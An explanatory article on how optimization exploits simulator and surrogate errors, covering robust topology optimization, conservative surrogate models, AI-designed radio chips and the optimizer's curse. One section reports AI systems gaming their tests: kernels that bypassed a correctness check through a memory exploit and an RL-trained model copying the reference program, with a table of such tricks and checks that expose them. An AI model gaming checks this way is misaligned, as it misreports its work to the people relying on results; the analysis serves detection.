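A safety margin covers errors in strength, but a flexible device can fail because its parts are slightly too thick as well as too thin. Manufacturers often make very small devices by etching, which can remove too much material or too little. Robust topology optimization puts this variation into the score by testing three versions of each design: thinned, nominal and thickened. The program then tries to

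minimize max(c_thin, c_nominal, c_thick)

where c is the quantity the engineer wants to reduce, such as compliance. The design therefore improves only if its worst version does.

All three versions come from one set of densities. The program blurs the densities, as a density filter does, and then uses three thresholds to turn them back into solid and empty regions. Suppose the thresholds are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the program averages each point over 50 nanometers on either side. Along a straight edge, the blurred density rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 nanometers. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the edge inward by 20 nanometers, and lowering it to 0.3 moves the edge outward by the same distance.

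This also sets a minimum width. The blurred density of a bar 60 nanometers wide never exceeds 60/100, or 0.6, so the bar vanishes from the thinned version, where only bars at least 70 nanometers wide survive. Gaps narrower than 70 nanometers close up in the thickened version. A mechanism that relies on a one-node hinge breaks when thinned and gets a very poor score, so the search moves away from such hinges. Sarkar and Kumar used this kind of scoring for their pressure-driven grippers and inverters.

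At nominal dimensions, the robust design usually performs worse than the best design optimized for those dimensions alone. It can never score better, because the program could have chosen the robust design in that search too. Suppose the best nominal design has a flexible neck 40 nanometers wide, and the robust one has a neck of the same length that is 70 nanometers wide. The wider neck resists bending (70/40)³, or about 5.4, times as strongly, so less of the input energy reaches the output. But if etching removes 20 nanometers from each side, the first neck disappears, while the second is still 30 nanometers wide.

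Even the surviving neck would have less than a tenth of its intended resistance to bending. Wider necks vary proportionally less, which favors spreading the bending over a longer and thicker part of the mechanism. The engineer also has to run up to three finite-element calculations at each step instead of one, and has to know how far the edges can move. If the factory sometimes removes 40 nanometers from each side, the 70-nanometer neck will also vanish.

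The three versions also cover only one kind of error. Thinning or thickening a straight column evenly on both sides leaves it straight, so the score would not reflect the loss of strength that Shen and Wadee calculated unless the engineer added versions with a bow and rippled walls.

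## What changes when the simulator is a neural network or the designer is a language model?

Testing a thinned and a thickened version of every design can triple the number of simulations, and each further operating condition adds more. Engineers can avoid running many of these simulations by using a surrogate model, usually a neural network trained on past designs to predict a simulator's results. A prediction takes a fraction of a second, so a search can cover far more candidates. But the network adds its own errors to the simulator's. The network's errors tend to be largest for designs unlike those in its training data, and an optimizer will often produce such designs when searching for improvements on past ones.

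### How an optimizer leaves the data behind

An invented example with one adjustable dimension, x, shows the problem. Suppose a design's true score is 10x − x², which peaks at x = 5, and every past design had x between 0 and 2. The best-fitting straight line through those designs' scores is about 8x + 0.67.

| x | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 9 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16 |
| 5 | 40.7 | 25 |
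| 10 | 80.7 | 0 |

Between 0 and 2 the line is never wrong by more than 0.67, so a test on past designs would make it look excellent. Gradient ascent then repeats the step

x_new = x + η × (slope of the prediction at x)

where η sets the step size. The slope is always 8, so x keeps growing. The real design improves until x reaches 5 and then gets worse, while the predicted score goes on rising.

A neural network can fit the recorded designs more closely than a straight line can, but ordinary training does little to control its predictions for other designs. A design with dozens of dimensions can also differ from the recorded ones in many more ways, and most combinations of values may not be workable. Physics-aware training limits these errors by measuring the real device at every step, so it can't be used if the device does not exist yet or each measurement is too expensive.

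### Training the network to be pessimistic

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, addressed the case in which the optimizer has only a fixed set of past results. Their method looks for overrated designs during training and lowers the network's predictions for them. It repeats three steps:

1. Take a recorded design and move it through 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network.
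2. Calculate the network's prediction for the resulting design, which is likely to be too high.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss below.

loss = ½ × average of (prediction − recorded score)² + α × (average prediction for designs found by ascent − average prediction for recorded designs)

The first term trains the network as usual. The second lowers predictions for designs found by ascent and raises them for recorded designs, because lowering alone could make the network underestimate everything. If α is too small, the overrated designs remain, and if it is too large, the optimizer can't move away from the data. The program therefore adjusts α during training to keep the average prediction for designs found by ascent no more than a set amount above the average for recorded ones. For designs described by continuous numbers, that amount is half a standard deviation of the recorded scores.

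To produce a new design, the program starts from the best recorded one and again takes 50 steps. More steps would take it into regions that were not searched for errors during training. Trabucco and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the average prediction for designs found by ascent does not exceed their average true score, but the prediction for an individual design can still be too high.

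They tested the method on seven tasks and kept the 128 most promising designs from each run. Counting only the best of the 128, theirs was the only method that beat the best recorded design on every task. Its average score, on a scale that makes the tasks comparable, was 0.985, against 0.852 for the next best method, which averaged the predictions of several ordinary networks. The median design is more informative for an engineer who can afford to build only one or two. These are the median true scores on the four tasks with continuous variables:

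| Task | Best recorded design | Ascent on an ordinary network | Ascent on a conservative network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a four-legged "ant" robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |

On the robot tasks, ordinary ascent usually made the designs much worse than the best one already on record. Conservative training prevented most of this decline for the two robot bodies, but its typical design was still no real improvement on the best recorded one. The invented example suggests a reason, since a cautious model of those data would stop the search near x = 2, with a score of about 16, and miss the real peak of 25.

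Ordinary ascent scored highest on the superconductor task, but the "true" score there came from another trained model, as it did for two of the other tasks. Two models with similar training data may share some errors, so a design that exploits one could also score well on the other. The robots existed only in simulation, so the benchmark doesn't show how any of these designs would perform when built.

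### Radio chips that look like QR codes

More recent work on radio-frequency chips has produced designs that were fabricated. These chips have passive structures between their transistors, which are pieces of metal that match impedances and combine or filter signals. Designers usually assemble them from familiar shapes. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead divides the area into small square tiles, each either metal or empty, and uses a program to choose the pattern. An 18 by 18 grid allows about 10⁹⁷ patterns.

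A full electromagnetic simulation of one pattern takes a few minutes. At three minutes each, 100,000 candidates would take about seven months, so designers often use a neural network to score candidates during the search and run the full simulation only on promising ones. Electronics For You reports that the Princeton group's fabricated circuits matched designs by experienced engineers and sometimes outperformed them. The headline of Toohey (2026), *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, omits the "sometimes". Beating a human design also doesn't show that the network's predictions were accurate, because a chip could do so and still fall well short of its predicted performance.

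Other groups have built devices this way. *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner* (2026) describes a surrogate network that predicts how a tile pattern reflects and transmits signals, and a genetic algorithm that searches its predictions. The researchers built two Doherty amplifiers, a type that stays efficient below full power. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) reports two prototypes with "excellent measured performance". These measurements are good evidence about the finished amplifiers but weaker evidence about the surrogate, because engineers don't normally build candidates that a full simulation has rejected.

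Zhou and Sengupta (2026) write in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* that engineers have "no established method to understand what went wrong" when a search for a tile pattern misses its target or a finished chip behaves differently from its design. The patterns contain isolated metal islands, and tiles that touch only at a corner. A corner contact was often a numerical error in the topology optimization programs, but on these chips it is a narrow neck of real metal that acts as a small inductor, so any analysis of the pattern has to account for it.

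### Repairing a failed layout

Zhou and Sengupta tried to find the faults with a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it each pattern as rows of text characters, with no calculator, simulator or other tools. It first had to describe 22 patterns as ordinary circuits and predict their behavior. It traced the connections correctly in all 22, except that it missed one isolated tile. The features it predicted were typically too low in frequency, by about 16 percent for the patterns from the genetic algorithm.

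A consistent shift is fairly easy to correct. Multiplying the predicted frequencies for those patterns by 1.19 cut the average error in the reflected signal from 0.28 to 0.08. Zhou and Sengupta warn that they chose and tested this factor on the same eight patterns, so it may not apply to others.

The repair test used seven other patterns, which had failed their specifications in an earlier study. The model could change up to 12 tiles in each and had five rounds, with a full electromagnetic simulation after each proposal. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. Its first proposals, made before any feedback on its own changes, had already improved all seven but brought only two within specification.

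One repair changed just two tiles. The model identified a large piece of metal connected only to ground, and proposed disconnecting it and joining it to the signal path, where it would add capacitance. It predicted that the signal loss would fall from 0.799 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulated loss was 0.456 decibels.

The model predicted losses almost exactly for designs at 40 gigahertz, but at 80 gigahertz its predictions were typically only about three quarters of the simulated losses. An engineer relying on these predictions alone would have accepted some repairs that fell short. Zhou and Sengupta ran each repair only once and did not compare the model with a simple search given the same five simulations, so it is unclear how much of the success came from understanding the circuit.

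Nobody built the repaired patterns. The model was fixing designs that the simulator had rejected, which is different from catching an error in the simulator. The language model that spotted a checkerboard in a picture of an optimized structure came closer to catching such an error, since there was no sign of a problem in the numerical log.

### Programs that passed without doing the work

Language models can also propose the changes in an evolutionary search. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used them this way in its AI CUDA Engineer, announced in February 2025. The task was to rewrite standard machine-learning operations as faster CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the models included DeepSeek's R1 and several of OpenAI's reasoning models, and Sakana reported speedups as high as 10 to 100 times.

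Outsiders who examined the kernels could not confirm the speedups. The company then admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's revision of a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks, lists several ways programs have passed such tests. The last column of the table gives a possible check for each.

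| What the program does | Why it passes | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a ready-made library routine | The routine gives the right answer | Forbid such calls |
| Contains a new kernel but never runs it | Simpler code elsewhere gives the right answer | Record which code runs |
| Does nothing | The checker reads a correct answer already in memory | Overwrite that memory before the test |

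A program that does nothing runs extremely fast, so a search for speed will strongly favor it. Leftover charge similarly raised the scores of some of Garvie's evolved circuits.

Physical limits provide another check, much as the average gain test does for antennas. A kernel that adds two 1-gigabyte arrays and stores the result has to move 3 gigabytes to or from memory. On a processor that can move 3,000 gigabytes per second, that takes at least a millisecond. If the reported time is a tenth of that, either the kernel skipped most of the work or the timer was wrong.

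Training a model on its test scores can make the problem worse, because the training reinforces whatever earned a high score. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained this way, through reinforcement learning, to write kernels on 180 KernelBench tasks. The researchers found that reward hacking, the usual machine-learning term for exploiting a loophole, was prevalent. For example, the model copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. They added strict rules to the checker to prevent this.

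Rules like these stop only the tricks that somebody has thought of. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a more general way to detect tricks, which is to score the code on a second set of tasks that the agent cannot use. If the score rises on the first set but not on the second, the agent has probably raised its score without improving the code. The researchers applied this method to thousands of runs with three leading models.

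Dharna and colleagues argue that the abilities of modern AI models can make such failures worse. The kernel cases partly support this. Random mutation is unlikely to produce a working program that calls a library routine instead of implementing a new kernel, but a language model can easily write one.

### Agents that use engineering tools

Some language models now operate the same design software as engineers. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to design a 240 to 251 gigahertz radio transmitter. The model ran commercial circuit and electromagnetic simulators and designed the transmitter's parts, including the oscillator and antenna, with some human involvement. The reported output power of about 3 to 4 milliwatts appears to come from simulation, though the calculation included stray electrical effects extracted from the layout.

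Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports on three devices that were built from Claude's designs: a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. All three worked without any fixes to their circuitry. About a year earlier, the models Anthropic tested could not reliably lay out a circuit board. EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) identifies the model and the company that built the devices.

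These boards probably worked for much the same reason most human designs do. A language model that reads datasheets and picks standard parts will mostly produce conventional circuits, which use each part within the limits its manufacturer guarantees. Thompson's search was not biased toward such circuits. Language models' advantage here may shrink if developers train them heavily on simulator scores. *AI-driven technique could help engineers design analog chips faster* (Zewe, 2026) describes an MIT method that teaches a small model analog chip design through reinforcement learning over repeated attempts. The small model matched or outperformed much larger ones, but this kind of training can also reinforce any circuit that benefits from a fault in the test.

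Anthropic was testing its own product, and three prototypes are too few to estimate how often such boards fail. Most automatic layout tools work well only under strictly controlled conditions, and Posch (2026), in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, asked whether the same was true of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI claims can turn a circuit diagram into a complete board layout. Independent engineers could find out by choosing the devices themselves, building every board the model produces and reporting the failures as well as the successes.

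## Why does more search find more of a model's errors?

Optimization keeps the designs that score highest, and a design can score highly either because it is good or because the test scores it too highly. Similarly, a report that counted only the working boards would make GPT-6 Astra look better than it is.

### The optimizer's curse

For each candidate design, let

score = true quality + error

and let the test be unbiased, so that the error averages zero over all the candidates. The winner's error still tends to be positive, because candidates with positive errors are more likely to win. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions, where the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate even if the estimates are unbiased. If three options are equally good, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high.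 With 30 options it is about two standard deviations too high, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

In a real search the candidates also differ in quality. Take 1,000 candidates whose quality and error are independent, follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and each have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution:

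(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For n = 1,000 this is 3.24, so the winner scores about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread in scores, so each accounts for half of the winner's score. The engineer expects a design 4.6 standard deviations above the average and gets one 2.3 above. The best design in the batch has a quality of about 3.2, so the search usually misses it.

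With a million candidates, the winner scores 6.9, of which 3.4 is error. The longer search raised the winner's error and its quality by equal amounts, so it was still worth running.

Smaller errors matter much less, because their share of the winning score depends on the square of the error's spread. The table again uses 1,000 candidates.

| Spread of the error, relative to quality | Winner's score | True quality | Error |
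|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.26 | 3.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

### Rare, large errors

Very large errors almost never occur in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution they are rare, but common enough that a long search will eventually find one.

In a hypothetical example, a test scores 999 in 1,000 candidates with no error and overrates the other one by 20 because that design contains a loophole. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, as before, and does not depend on whether a design has a loophole.

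| Candidates tested | Chance of including the loophole | Winner's average quality | Average quality with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 percent | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 percent | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63 percent | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Here, testing 1,000 candidates produces a worse design than testing 100. In much longer searches, quality slowly recovers because the program can choose the best of several designs that exploit the loophole. But quality can fall again if even rarer designs have even larger errors.

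Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this while studying how developers train language models on imperfect rewards. They considered candidates scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of unselected candidates. If the errors instead have thin enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated a case with heavy-tailed errors, most of them tiny. As selection became stricter, average quality rose at first, then fell sharply to the unselected average.

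### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually phrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The examples in the last column come from earlier sections.

| Variant | Why the score and the goal separate | Engineering example |
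|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the score also selects for its noise | A lucky count in the one-second test of the iCE40 oscillator |
| Extremal | The search reaches designs for which the usual relationship no longer holds | Closely spaced wires whose gain NEC exaggerates |
| Causal | An action changes the score without improving what it measures | A kernel that bypasses the correctness check |
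| Adversarial | Someone with different goals influences the score | None among the evolved circuits, which have no goals |

The optimizer's curse is the regressional variant. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it, but an engineer who knows the size of the errors can allow for them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply with little warning. One cause is a model that is accurate enough for ordinary designs but too simple for optimized ones, like the straight-line surrogate in the last section. Another is a change in the physics, as when a diode burns out at a current that SPICE accepts.

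The categories overlap. The evolved circuits that picked up radio signals scored well because nearby computers were a second cause of the frequency reading. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss such overlooked causes separately and argue that they worsen the regressional or extremal variant when a program only selects among candidates.

### Why simulator errors are worse than noise

Random measurement error is easy to expose by measuring again. If the engineer in the first example remeasures the winner, the new reading has a fresh error, and the score drops from 4.6 to about 2.3. Rerunning a solver does not expose its error in this way, because the same program normally returns the same result for the same design.

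Solver errors also depend on the design, so similar designs have similar errors. A child that inherits most of its parent's wire layout will inherit most of the layout's exaggerated gain, and a mutation can then add to it. Independent draws from a normal distribution would produce an error of 10 standard deviations about once in 10²³ candidates, but a search that adds a tenth of a standard deviation at a time can reach that error in 100 successful steps.

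Gradient-based programs can follow errors in the same way, because the slope of the score is the slope of the quality plus the slope of the error. Near the best real design, the slope of the quality is close to zero, so even a slight slope in the error determines which way the program moves. If d is the distance from that design, let

quality = best − ½kd²

error = sd

where k measures how sharply quality falls away and s is the slope of the error. The score is highest at d = s/k. There, the program reports an improvement of s²/(2k) over the best real design, while the true quality has fallen by exactly that amount.

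*First and Second Order Shape Optimization based on Restricted Mesh Deformations* (2018) proposes a way to avoid "spurious descent directions", changes to a shape that seem to improve it only because of errors from the mesh. Checkerboard patterns are a severe example.

### What a physical test leaves in place

Building and measuring every candidate removes the errors of the solver and its equations, but the measured score still contains three others:

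measured score = true quality + advantage in the tested conditions + credit for unwanted behavior + measurement noise

In this formula, true quality is how well a design performs the intended task across its whole operating envelope. The second term is the design's performance in the test minus its performance across that envelope. This difference is large for a circuit that works well only on one chip, and measuring the circuit on that chip again will not reveal it.

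The third term comes from the score itself. *Numerical Models and Solvers* (2022), a chapter of the textbook *Engineering Design Optimization*, gives the example of an optimizer that minimizes a car's drag and might flatten the car to zero height unless someone specifies the space inside. Testing in a wind tunnel would not correct this, because a nearly flat car really has very little drag.

### Discounts and penalties

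Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. In the normal example, with scores measured from the average, this means

expected quality = score / (1 + σ²)

where σ is the spread of the error relative to that of quality. If σ is 1, the engineer should halve every score. This corrects the expectation but leaves the ranking unchanged.

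The ranking can change when some scores are more reliable than others. A design with a score of 4 and σ = 1 has an expected quality of 2. Another with a score of 3 and σ = 0.5 has an expected quality of 2.4, so it is the better choice. The calculation requires a realistic estimate of σ, which is hard to get for designs unlike any built before.

A simpler approach subtracts a penalty from the scores of uncertain designs, much as conservative objective models lower a network's predictions for designs far from its data. In finite element analysis, software can estimate the solver's error for each design. *Robust regularization of topology optimization problems with a posteriori error estimators* (2017) proposes penalizing designs that cause large errors. The later *Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator* reports that some penalties gave designs very close to those from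 more accurate and expensive analysis. But the results depended strongly on the size of the penalty, and the paper offers no theoretical justification for them.

### Trust regions

An engineer with a cheap model and a costly one can use the cheap model for most of the search and check it regularly. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, describe a method that adjusts how far the search can go between checks:

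1. Adjust the cheap model so that its value and slope match the costly model's at the current design.
2. Use the cheap model to look for a better design within a distance δ, the trust radius.
3. Run the costly model on the proposed design and calculate r = actual improvement / predicted improvement.
4. Move to the proposed design if the costly model confirms an improvement. Otherwise, stay put.
5. Reduce δ if r is below about 0.1, and increase it if r is above about 0.75. Otherwise, set δ to the length of the step just tried. Then repeat.

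The surrogate in the last section was a straight line, so the search kept increasing x without limit, although the true score, 10x − x², peaked at x = 5. A straight line also works as the surrogate here if the program redraws it at each new design. This run starts at x = 0 with δ = 2, and halves or doubles δ when needed.

| Current x | δ | Proposed x | Predicted gain | Actual gain | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
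| 0 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 | Move; double δ |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 8 | 0.33 | Move; keep δ |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 | −8 | −1 | Stay; halve δ |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Stay; halve δ |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Move; the slope is now zero |

Alexandrov and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the method converges from any starting design to a stationary point of the slow model, where the model's slope is zero. This is usually a local optimum, and a better design may exist elsewhere. Their proof covers only problems without constraints, but most engineering problems have some. It also requires slopes from the slow model, but *A surrogate management framework using rigorous trust-regions steps* (2011) describes a version of the method that doesn't need them.

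The guarantee does not extend to the real object. If the slower model is a finite-element program that overestimates the stiffness of checkerboard patterns, a trust-region search can still converge on one.

### Second solvers and held-out conditions

Rescoring the winner with a second solver can show how much of its score is error. If the two solvers' errors are independent, the second solver will on average give the winner in the 1,000-candidate example its true quality of 2.3. Averaging both solvers' scores during the search is even better, because it halves the variance of the error and raises the winner's quality to 2.6.

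Most of this benefit disappears if the solvers share their errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the two results reduces the variance by only 5 percent. Two programs that use the same four-node elements on the same mesh would make the same error on a checkerboard pattern. *Design of metamaterial-based heat manipulators by isogeometric shape optimization* (2022) describes a check that uses a single program. The researchers optimized a shape on a coarse mesh, then refined the mesh without changing the shape. They accepted meshes with errors of up to 4 percent for later runs.

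Held-out conditions, such as chips and temperatures not used in the search, do the same for the operating envelope. But if engineers use the held-out test to choose among designs, it becomes part of the search. If 20 finalists are equally good, the one with the best held-out result will look better than it is by about 1.9 standard deviations of the test's error.

### When errors do no harm

Many optimized designs work well even though every simulator has errors, including the ST5 antenna and Funes's LEGO table. Published results overstate how often designs succeed, because those that fail when built are less likely to appear in papers. Still, the argument about selection is consistent with success under several conditions.

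An error that is the same for every design doesn't change which design is chosen, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. An error that varies slowly from design to design has little effect. In the formula above, the loss is s²/(2k), so halving the slope of the error cuts the loss to a quarter. *Towards realizable free material optimization via energy bound hierarchy* (2026) describes structures whose main load paths stayed the same on a finer mesh, although the calculated benefit of adding stiff material fell by 1 to 5 percent.

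Errors also matter less when the real differences between designs are large. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing equals the standard deviation of the error, the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 standard deviations. When the spacing is three times as large, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07 standard deviations.

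Errors can offset the selection effect if the test tends to underrate good designs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for normal distributions in which error and quality are correlated. If the error has half the spread of quality and a correlation of −0.5 with it, high scores are correct on average. If the correlation is +0.5 instead, quality accounts for about 71 percent of a high score on average.

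The most useful guarantee is a limit on the error. If the error is never larger than b in either direction for any design the search can reach, then

quality of the winner ≥ quality of the best design − 2b

because the winner may be overrated by b and the best design underrated by b. This holds however long the search runs. But the limit must apply to every reachable design. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of AI risk, makes the same distinction between a limit of this kind and an error that is merely small on tested examples. Measurements of past designs cannot establish such a limit for unfamiliar ones, so an engineer who wants to rely on it may have to restrict the search to the kinds of design for which somebody has checked the simulator.
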